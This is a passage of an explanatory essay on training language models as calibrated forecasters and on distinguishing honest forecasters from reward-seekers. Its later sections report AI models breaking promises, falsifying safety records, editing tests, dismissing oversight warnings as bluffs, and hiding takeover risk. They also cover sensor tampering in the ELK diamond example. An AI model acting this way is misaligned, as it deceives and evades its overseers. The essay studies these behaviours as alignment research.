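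This makes a single outcome a noisy training signal. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, a small model was rewarded for getting close to the answer. In another, a random draw first turned the answer into 0 or 100, so that an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of becoming 100. Levy ran the random version twice. One run performed nearly as well as the model trained on exact answers, and the other performed closer to a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

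To reduce noise, Levy replaced the outcome with the current price on Polymarket, a betting site where a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. After training on 512 questions, a very small model matched the prices better than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. But this method again rewards agreement with a judge, in this case a crowd of bettors, so training on more outcomes is a safer way to reduce noise than training on prices.

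### Keeping the future out

The procedure works only if the model has no access to the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leak. The material the model reads can contain later information, or its pretraining text can already include the outcome. Leaks inflate test results and can also spoil the training. If the material often contains the answer, the model scores best by reporting 99%, and it may then be just as confident about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

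*Future-as-Label* kept later information out of the briefing by dropping every article with a missing or ambiguous publication time. Its questions were also written without hindsight, because a question written afterwards, such as "Will the minister resign over the ferry contract?", reveals that the ferry contract became a scandal. To keep the model from relying on memorised outcomes, the paper used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its pretraining text ends. Outsiders can more easily verify *AlphaBet*'s safeguard against memorisation, because its earliest training forecast is dated four days after the public release of the model it trained.

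Small leaks matter when the differences between forecasters are small. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published comparisons, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past questions, slightly better than the 0.111 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. However, 1.65% of the system's search results contained later information. If leaks had given away the answers to 3% of the questions, they could account for the whole lead.

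The resolver can cause a subtler problem if its mistakes follow a pattern. If it tends to answer "no" whenever an event got little press coverage, a capable model could learn this and would score best by reporting low probabilities for obscure events, including those it expects to happen. Turtel and colleagues argue that the resolver's mistakes only add noise, since the model cannot influence the resolver, but this holds only for random mistakes. The observation here is the resolver's verdict, just as it was the gauge's reading when a leaf blocked the funnel.

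### What *Future-as-Label* found

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 later questions from the same pipeline and on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They compared the trained model with Qwen3-32B without this training, the median of seven of that model's attempts, and a model from the same family with about seven times as many weights, also without this training.

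| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, pipeline questions | Calibration error, pipeline questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. On the pipeline's own questions, it improved the Brier score by about 19%. Taking the median of seven attempts helped little, so the gain did not come from reducing random variation between attempts.

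Before training, though, the model barely beat 0.25, the Brier score for reporting 50% every time. The larger model had no forecasting training either, so the trained model's better score shows how much the training helps, but not how well a large model would do with the same training.

### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

*Future-as-Label* used the logarithmic score. In theory, any strictly proper score would have worked, since an honest report gets the best expected score under all of them. The second paper tested whether the choice matters in practice. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, five times on the same 7,076 questions, changing only the scoring rule, and tested each version on 965 other questions. The events were 7 to 90 days away and ranged from politics to sport.

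Two of the rules were the logarithmic and Brier scores. The spherical score divides the linear reward, which by itself encourages exaggeration, by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the report. This makes it proper. With a belief of 70%, the honest report earns 0.76 on average, compared with 0.70 for a report of 100%. The other two rules, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most by choosing where the convex curve behind every proper score bends. The curve for Beta(2,8) bends most at low probabilities, while the curve for Beta(8,8) bends most in the middle, which puts nearly 1,300 times as much weight on errors around 50% as on errors around 10%.

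The ranking score in the table is the chance that an event that happened was given a higher probability than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Higher is better for the logarithmic and ranking scores, and lower is better for the other two.

| Rule used in training | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
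| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five trained versions had better Brier scores than the untrained model. (Always reporting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would score 0.204.) But the trained versions' calibration errors differed by a factor of two. The same ideal report gets the best expected score under every rule, but no model reached it. Training lasted 200 steps of 32 questions, less than one pass through the data, and each rule penalizes some mistakes more than others during training. Beta(8,8) gives nearly the same score to reports of 5% and 15%, which may be why the model trained with it was so poorly calibrated on a set of mostly unlikely events.

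The small differences in the table are not very reliable. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random starting points each, the logarithmic version had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the two versions had the same ranking score. The logarithmic version remained better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066. The versions also used different amounts of computing, because the Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much text per forecast as the spherical one.

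### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters with similar Brier scores can have different faults. Satopää and Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped devise a statistical method that divides a forecaster's error into three parts, called bias, information and noise. A rain forecaster would be biased if it reported 40% on average when rain fell on 30% of days. Information is the extent to which its reports are higher before wet days than before dry ones. Noise is variation unrelated to the weather, as when two forecasts from the same evening's record are 20% and 45%.

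By this estimate, training with the logarithmic rule improved the Brier score by 6.1% of the untrained model's score through less bias, 2.6% through less noise and only 1.3% through better information. The Brier rule gained 5.8% from less bias, 0.4% from less noise and 3.7% from better information. This contrast between the two rules held across the repeated runs, unlike the ranking of their overall scores. Training with Beta(8,8) made the reports noisier.

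Averaging several attempts removes noise but cannot add information, so the Brier-trained model suits a system that can ask many times. If a program must control a sluice gate based on a single report, the steadier model trained with the logarithmic score may be the better choice. The percentages come from a fitted model of how forecasts behave, and their sum differs from the measured improvement by one or two points.

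Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the company built the training questions with its own software. *Future-as-Label* also has four authors, all from the company. Its post *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) promotes a forecasting model that customers can have trained for their own field. But the company published the data and weights from *Future-as-Label*, so others can check that result, and AlphaBet, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon, also found gains from outcome training.

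### Additions that undo a proper score

Turtel and colleagues protected the scoring rule by leaving out two standard parts of the training algorithm, including the division by the spread of the group's scores, which Bereket and Leskovec had found to cause overconfidence. *AlphaBet* has since tested this division on a news-forecasting agent. As training went on, the division steadily worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores and pushed the reported probabilities towards extremes. The model's top choice was still right about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

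The other omission is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which developers often add so that training doesn't damage the model's other abilities. With the penalty, the reward no longer depends only on the forecast. Suppose an oracle believes the chance of rain is 70%, but before training it wrote "40%" nine times in ten and "70%" otherwise. Under the Brier score, "70%" is better by 0.09 on average. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the reward is greatest when the oracle still writes "40%" on 79% of its attempts. With a weight of 0.01, the oracle in this example writes "70%" almost every time.

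Honest forecasts of rare disasters are harder to protect. If the oracle understates the risk that a dam will fail, the Brier score gives so little extra reward for honesty that even a penalty weight of 0.01 would outweigh it, and the oracle would keep reporting the same probability.

In both papers, the programs treated any report below 0.1% as 0.1% to avoid infinite losses under the logarithmic score. The model therefore earns the same reward whether it reports a chance of one in a million or one in a thousand, so training cannot teach it to distinguish the two.

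### Forecasters that do their own research

In the methods described so far, a program gives the model its news. *AlphaBet* trains a model to look for evidence itself, as a practical forecaster would. At each forecast date, the model can search an archive that ends on that date, read articles and run calculations before it reports a probability. It forecasts the same event on several dates as news accumulates, so the 1,028 training events provide 3,965 forecasting tasks.

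The model can then fall short by failing to find available evidence or by reporting the wrong probability given what it found. A proper score penalises both, but only the second is relevant to honesty, because an oracle that never looks at the barometer can still report its belief faithfully.

To separate the gain from better searching from the gain from better forecasting, the AlphaBet team saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave each set to several models that could not search. Every one of them forecast better with the articles found after training, improving its Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. When given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from better turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model was also better by 0.035 when neither had any articles, which suggests that it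 had learned a good deal about how such questions usually turn out.

Overall, the training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores add up the errors over all the possible answers to each question, so they are higher than the yes-or-no scores above. When the team trained on only one date per event, the score was 0.668. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts more than two weeks ahead. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the model wasn't rewarded for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

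*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the risk of leaks by training models on events that haven't happened yet. At eight each evening, the system gives the model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the live web and submits its forecasts. The next evening, the system collects the outcomes, scores the forecasts and updates the model's weights. Over eight days, three small models improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

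This is close to the rain-gauge arrangement, but the outcomes are recorded less reliably. On average, the system discarded 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve an answer at scoring time. If those include questions about postponed events, the model learns the chance of an event given that the question is settled on time. The models could also look up prices on betting sites, so they may have partly learned to find and repeat the crowd's forecast, which works only for questions people have bet on.

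### AI against expert human forecasters

By December 2026 the best AI systems were about level with expert human forecasters on ordinary questions. The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, which gives the same questions to bots and to ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer 2026 tournament.

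Other contests gave similar results. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville was working with a company that builds such agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test.

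That last comparison is weaker, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the institute estimates how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people whose forecasts are two years old. Good Judgment has a stake in this, since its business is superforecasting. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

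Some ForecastBench questions also come with a betting-market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters in August and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that demonstrably beat the price it had been given. The superforecasters didn't demonstrably beat the price either. Every model in AlphaBet's tests also did worse than the market crowd.

These standings are weak evidence about the effect of outcome training. The leading ForecastBench system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into parts, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Much of its success may come from these steps.

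### From the training questions to other questions

The experiments give good evidence that outcome training produces better-calibrated reports on questions like the training questions. Some of the improvement also transfers to other questions. *Future-as-Label*'s gains held on questions people had written independently, and FutureWorld's models, trained only on yes-or-no questions, also improved on multiple-choice and numerical ones. But nearly all of these questions concern public events a few days to a few months away.

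Part of what the models learned may apply only to that kind of question. In the five-rule experiment, only 27% of the training events happened, and training lowered the reported probabilities. Reduced bias accounts for 58% to 78% of the estimated gain, depending on the rule. A model that has learned that newsworthy possibilities usually don't happen could be badly calibrated on questions where the answer is usually "yes". Turtel and colleagues say that future work should vary the share of events that happen, and Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions as an open problem for the field.

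Conditional questions, like those about the sluice gate, are more worrying because a guardrail depends on them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander interviewed thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one.

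More varied training questions could reduce these weaknesses, but they would not show what the model does when nobody will check its answers. In these experiments, a program scored every answer against a recorded outcome, in both training and testing. The results therefore cannot distinguish an honest oracle from a reward-seeker that is honest only when it will be scored, like the one in the example of the unscored gauge.

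## Telling an honest forecaster from one that seeks reward

Suppose engineers train an honest oracle and a reward-seeker on the station's rain gauge until their average penalties match. Both oracles then give the same report every evening, because a proper score gives honest reports the lowest expected penalty. More training on the gauge won't separate them, because training changes a network only where a different answer would have scored better.

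The two oracles respond differently to news about the scoring. If the station announces that a new program will take over the scoring next week, the reward-seeker may change its report a lot. The honest oracle has no reason to, since the announcement is irrelevant to whether it will rain.

### Where the two models part

One such case is a question whose outcome arrives after grading has ended. In *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun imagines a model called Requiem that makes superb one-week and two-week forecasts. On 7 August 2032, its users ask about the presidential election on 7 November. The answer is more polished than Requiem's short-range forecasts, but events soon contradict it, even on intermediate questions that Requiem should have found easy. During training, Requiem always received its reward soon after answering, so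 engineers could check a forecast against events only if it resolved within about a month. A reward model judged longer-range forecasts immediately. Requiem may have been able to make a good three-month forecast, but its training had never rewarded it for making one.

The two oracles also behave differently when a judge grades their reasoning instead of the result. Suppose a meteorologist marks each evening's written explanation before seeing the gauge reading. A falling barometer makes it easy to argue for rain, but an obscure pattern in the wind record has led both oracles to believe that the chance is only 30%. The honest oracle reports 30% and gives a weak explanation, while the reward-seeker reports 80% and writes a fluent paragraph about the barometer.

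A reward-seeker may also answer differently when it thinks nobody will score its answer, as with the gauge over the hill. Even a suspicion of this can make its reports less accurate. If a program scores a random half of the answers, the honest report still earns the most, and Arun expects occasional scoring to work almost as well as constant scoring. But any competing reward then has more influence. Suppose a bonus for confident-sounding forecasts moves the highest-earning report from 0.7 to 0.8 under constant scoring. If the oracle expects a score only half the time but the bonus every time, the same bonus moves that report to 0.9.

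Finally, someone else may control the score by the time the forecaster receives it. Arun's example is a forecast of whether AI systems will seize power from people. A reward-seeker may reason that, if they do, those systems will also control its reward. If it expects them to reward forecasters who hid the danger, reporting 0% earns it the most reward either way, because the new controllers will like that report if the takeover happens and the report will be correct if it doesn't. The reward-seeker therefore reports 0% whatever it believes. A proper score doesn't prevent this, because it would penalise the lie only if the takeover happened, and then nobody would apply it.

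### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These cases suggest an experiment in which we change only what a model believes about the scoring and see whether its answers change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports such an experiment on models from OpenAI, and provides the strongest evidence so far on whether training can produce reward-seekers.

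The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and research papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The styles work equally well, so a model that isn't trying to please the grader has no reason to choose the grader's style. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote ordinary code, and the researchers measured how much more often each style appeared in the code of the copy trained to believe the grader preferred it.

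Teaching the model only the grader's preference would have made the results ambiguous, because a helpful model might infer that users liked the same style. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been worse, because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned the same way.

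They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved at different points during the reinforcement learning that built up its abilities, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

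Another test of honesty had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then found it needed to finish its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
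|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the late checkpoint's columns is 78 percentage points, against 16 for the early checkpoint, but a tester who saw only the 9% would have called the late checkpoint more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety records, also showed a larger gap for the late checkpoint. In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats broken commitments as serious failures and that the grader would run the tests anyway, then planned to make the promise and break it.

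Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to seek reward. Redwood Research had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b on coding problems where editing the tests earned full marks, and the copy had learned to edit them. It shifted towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the gpt-oss-120b copy had apparently learned something broader than editing tests.

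The result is limited evidence about an oracle, because it comes from one training run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short pieces of programming, and none asked for a probability. The method also took a lot of adjustment to get working, so failing to find reward-seeking in a new model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't seek reward. But a flaw in the documents would not easily explain the growing gap between early and late checkpoints, because both were given the same documents.

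### Other signs that models track the grader

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) used a much simpler test on the same o3 checkpoints. The user asked for either an odd or an even number, and a data field in the prompt showed that the other kind would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed this hint more often than the early one or the finished o3. It did so even when the hint was written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, which it decoded step by step. When the field was labeled "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", it did not follow the hint, as one would expect if it was responding to the meaning of the incentive and not just to the presence of a hint.

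The same checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that a human would review its reasoning if it did. In some of those cases, it had concluded that the warning was a bluff. This is discouraging for any plan to keep an oracle honest by promising to score it.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, examined what models wrote while reasoning. On alignment tests, o3 remarked that it might be in such a test in 2% of cases early in its capabilities training and 20.6% late in it. In a test with falsified records, safety training reduced reasoning about oversight from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, it reduced reasoning about oversight only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the large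 drop meant that the model had better reasons for behaving well or had just stopped writing down the old ones.

Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal traces of attention to a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal pattern that represents the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence than a written remark because it shows that the pattern affects what the model does.

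### Why training may not produce reward-seekers

On the other side of the argument, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations with its coding tool and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies, in samples of real traffic. Successful cheating was also very rare during the part of o3's training when such reasoning increased.

In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) argues that much of the bad behaviour people do see comes from habit. Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that some automatic judge presumably scored highly. A user can convince the model that the mannerisms annoy him, and it will explain well why they fail, then use them again in the next paragraph. A model flexibly pursuing approval would drop the mannerisms once they stopped earning it.

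If an oracle habitually overstates its confidence by ten points, it will do so on both scored and unscored questions, so engineers can measure the error on questions scored with a rain gauge and correct it everywhere. A reward-seeker's error depends on who is scoring, so the same correction may not work on unscored questions, where nobody can measure the error.

nostalgebraist accepts that models do pursue rewards flexibly in some settings, and suggests that these are mostly settings that look like graded exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in tests by the evaluation organisation METR that METR could not give it a meaningful score, yet nostalgebraist, who uses it almost daily, has hardly ever seen it cheat. Other users report regular cheating in ordinary programming work, especially on long unsupervised jobs. The idea has had no controlled test, as nostalgebraist readily admits. Gui (2026),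 in *Coding or Cheating?*, takes a similar view of models that hunted for hidden answers to hard programming problems, calling this a shortcut that they learned from training exercises with leaky answers.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason for doubt, which is that several different motives could earn almost the maximum reward in training. A model might want the reward itself, want something else that high reward helps it get, or have a mix of narrower motives that together produce good scores. Wanting reward is a simple goal that applies to every task, so training reinforces it everywhere. Even so, the post calls it "far from certain" that training will produce this motive, partly because developers can adjust their instructions so that a well-meaning model also scores highly.

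This argument should favour an oracle trained only on reliable outcomes. Programming exercises often reward a model for noticing where the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants, but when rainfall forecasts are checked against a rain gauge under a proper score, attending to the scorer earns no extra reward. The danger is greater for an oracle built from a language model that has already had preference training and thousands of programming exercises, and the forecasters in the outcome-training experiments all started from language models. We don't yet know whether outcome training would weaken a habit of attending to the grader or just leave it unused. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), from the team that ran the belief experiment, lists a broader version of this question first, asking whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align.

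### Recursive forecasting

If developers cannot be sure of removing reward-seeking, they might still get honest forecasts by rewarding honesty. Arun's proposal, recursive forecasting, is meant to do this for a model like Requiem, which forecasts well when it expects a score soon and is not influenced by anything later. The model makes a chain of forecasts, each predicting the model's next one, instead of a single forecast that nobody can score for three months.

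On 7 August, the model believes that a debate on 1 September is equally likely to help or hurt a candidate in the November election. Her chance of winning will be 70% if it helps and 40% if it hurts, so her chance now is 55%. Suppose the debate goes well, October brings more good news, and she wins. The chain runs as follows, with the squared gap as the penalty.

| Date | Question to the model | Report | Scored against | Penalty |
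|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you predict on 7 September about your October forecast? | 55% | September's report, 70% | 0.0225 |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October? | 70% | October's report, 80% | 0.01 |
| 7 October | Will she win? | 80% | The result on 7 November, a win | 0.04 |

Each answer gets its score within about a month, which is as far ahead as Requiem cares.

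The argument for honesty runs backwards from the election. In October the model faces an ordinary forecast under a proper score, so its best report is its belief. In September it is predicting a number, X, which is October's report. The expected penalty for a report r is

E[(r − X)²] = (r − E[X])² + Var(X).

The model's September report can't change Var(X), the variance of the possible October reports, so its best report is their average, E[X]. If October's report will be honest, that average is the candidate's chance of winning as of September. (If the average were higher, that would already be a reason to raise the September estimate.) The same reasoning applies to the August report. A report of 55% receives a penalty of 0.0225 whether the debate helps or hurts the candidate. A report of 70% would receive no penalty if the debate helped but a penalty of 0.09 if it hurt, for an average of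 0.045.

Arun also argues that if the August model could foresee an error in September's report, the September model could presumably see it too, and would lose reward by making it. So the August model should expect the September model to avoid the error, and should forecast the election itself. Arun would explain this to the model, because the scheme depends on the model understanding where its reward comes from.

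The argument also requires the model to choose each report only to maximize that report's own score. This is the same short-sightedness that ruined Requiem's direct forecast, but here it keeps the reports honest. Suppose the October model believes 80% but is maximizing September's score as well as its own. Its best report is then 75%, halfway between its belief and September's 70%. If the model were maximizing only the scores of the first two links, it could report 50% on every date and lose no points on them.

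### The likeness to temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method in which a program learns to predict a final reward by comparing successive predictions. Its update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the prediction in the current state s, and V(s′) is the prediction in the next state s′. r is the reward received between the two states, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and α sets how far each comparison moves the prediction. In the election example, r is 0 until the result, γ is 1, V(s) is August's report and V(s′) is September's. If α is 0.1, a September report of 70% would raise the August prediction from 55% to 56.5%.

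Temporal difference learning mainly teaches a program to predict. Arun assumes that the model can already predict and needs only an incentive to do so, so the scheme might work before any training. If the model forecast poorly, engineers could train it on the differences between its reports, and the two methods would become nearly the same.

### How a small bias grows along the chain

Suppose the model slightly favors optimistic forecasts, as if it received an extra reward of 0.04 times its report. Under the squared penalty, its best report is then 0.02 higher than the number it expects. Suppose also that the candidate's true chance is 60% and no news arrives all autumn.

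In October the model reports 0.62. In September it expects 0.62 and reports 0.64. In August it expects 0.64 and reports 0.66. The three links have moved the first forecast by 0.06, though no single report was more than 0.02 from its target. If the same three months were divided into 13 weekly links, each adding 0.02, the forecast would move by 0.26, to 0.86, so shorter links are not always safer.

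Arun notes that the bias adds up linearly under the Brier score but compounds exponentially under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is still much better for rare events, because it heavily penalizes misreporting small probabilities. For an event with a 1% chance, a forecaster with the same preference for high numbers would report 7% in August under the Brier score and about 1.1% under the logarithmic score.

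Some faults don't build up this way. If the model knows little about elections, its ignorance affects the forecast only once, however long the chain. Arun also expects training to correct biases that do build up, because each one leaves a visible gap between one report and the next, but the correction could be slow. If a month's news typically moves a forecast by 15 points, engineers would need to average over about 225 links before a steady gap of 2 points stood out clearly from the noise.

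### What the scheme depends on

The developers must score the last report in the chain against a real outcome, so they must still control the scoring when that outcome arrives. Without that outcome, any set of reports that agreed with one another would earn full reward. The scheme therefore can't help forecast an AI takeover unless people can find a warning sign that would let them score the forecast well before the takeover. Any fault in the final measurement, such as a tampered sensor, would also distort the scores.

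The model must also believe the promise. If it suspects that the exercise is a test and that no score will follow, it goes back to writing whatever it thinks will impress a judge today. Arun recommends that developers build a record of keeping their commitments to AI systems. The late o3 checkpoint tended to treat warnings as bluffs, which suggests that models may be hard to convince.

Engineers also shouldn't use the oracle's forecasts to train another AI. Suppose they rewarded a second system whenever the oracle forecast that it would pass next year's safety audit. This would push the second system to find ways to fool the audit, because if it was going to succeed, an accurate oracle would forecast a pass and the system would be rewarded. The oracle's training scheme also assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome it predicts, such as the result of an election.

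Finally, the scheme is meant only for models that seek a high score. It would give no incentive for accuracy to a sycophantic model that tries to please the person asking, regardless of its score.

Arun's post reports no experiment, so recursive forecasting is still a proposal. It is also less needed than the election example suggests, because engineers can already score three-month forecasts immediately by using past events and hiding the outcomes, as Turtel and colleagues did. That works only for events after the model's pretraining text ends, a period that usually spans months. Recursive forecasting would matter more for questions about the next five years, but the chain there is longer, which gives small biases more steps over which to grow.

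### Can a model predict its own answers?

The scheme requires a model to forecast its own later reports, which raises the question of how well models can predict their own behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* on the models of the time. They asked a model to imagine receiving a certain prompt and to state, without writing out any reasoning, some property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter. They then gave it the prompt and compared its answer with the prediction.

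Untrained models did little better than guessing the most common answer. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. Binder and colleagues concluded that each model had some information about itself that another model could not learn from examples of its behaviour.

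The trained models could also roughly predict how often they would give each answer. If a model names an animal starting "ca" or "ba" on 70% of attempts, it should put a 70% chance on "a" as the second letter. Llama's average error on questions like this fell from 23 percentage points to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, though that training never showed it how often each answer occurred. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, its self-predictions partly shifted to match, agreeing with its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

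The ability did not extend to predicting the main character of a story the model would write, or even the length of a reply. Models also had no special insight into their own sycophancy. When asked whether it would abandon an answer if a user challenged it, Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

A forecast in October would follow pages of reasoning about news that doesn't exist in August, so it seems more like the story than the second letter. Smolin and Wilder's finding supports this comparison: much of the variation in a stated probability can come from the reasoning a model happens to write. But recursive forecasting needs less self-knowledge than its questions imply. A model that expects to be honest in October can report the candidate's chance of winning without introspection, since that is the average of the honest reports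 it might later make.

Self-knowledge matters mainly when a model's later reports will not be honest, and in that case it can cause errors. The 0.06 error in August arose because each report allowed for the bias in the next. A model with the same preference for optimism, but unaware of it, would have reported 0.62 on all three dates.

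## Asking about facts the sensors do not show

Recursive forecasting, like every method so far, trains the oracle to predict a measurement. If someone has tampered with the sensor, an honest oracle will predict the tampered reading. Its report is correct, but it will mislead anyone who assumes the reading is accurate.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system relies on a predictor that takes in a camera's recent pictures and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. The system searches for actions whose predicted pictures look good to people, and many of the sequences it considers are too complicated for people to follow.

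Suppose the search finds two plans. The first locks the doors when a thief approaches, and the predictor gives a 97% chance that the camera will show the diamond the next morning. The second lets the thief leave with the diamond but puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, and for this plan the predictor gives 99.9%. Both probabilities are honest and may be well calibrated, but a program that compares only these two numbers will choose the plan with the photograph.

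The predictor could hardly forecast that picture so well without representing the photograph somewhere in its calculations. People therefore want to ask it whether the diamond is still in the vault. The answer is a latent fact, because they can see only the camera's picture. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of training a model to answer such questions honestly "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK).

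Extra cameras would expose the photograph. Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every camera at once. The owners could also send an inspector into the vault on random nights and ask the oracle what the inspector will find. This turns the latent fact into an observation that a program can score. But the oracle would then be forecasting the inspector's verdict, which would be wrong if a fake diamond were good enough to fool the inspector too.

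### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal calculations to answer questions in words. Engineers train the reporter on simple nights, when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is so clumsy that people can be sure what happened. They then hope it will also answer honestly about complicated nights.

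Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up what the predictor's model represents and puts it into human terms. For example, if the model recorded what is at each point in space, the translator would find the diamond's position and check whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the pictures and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

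| Night | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief gives up | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | A hand, then a photograph | No | No |
| The system swaps in a photograph between two frames | The diamond | No | Yes |

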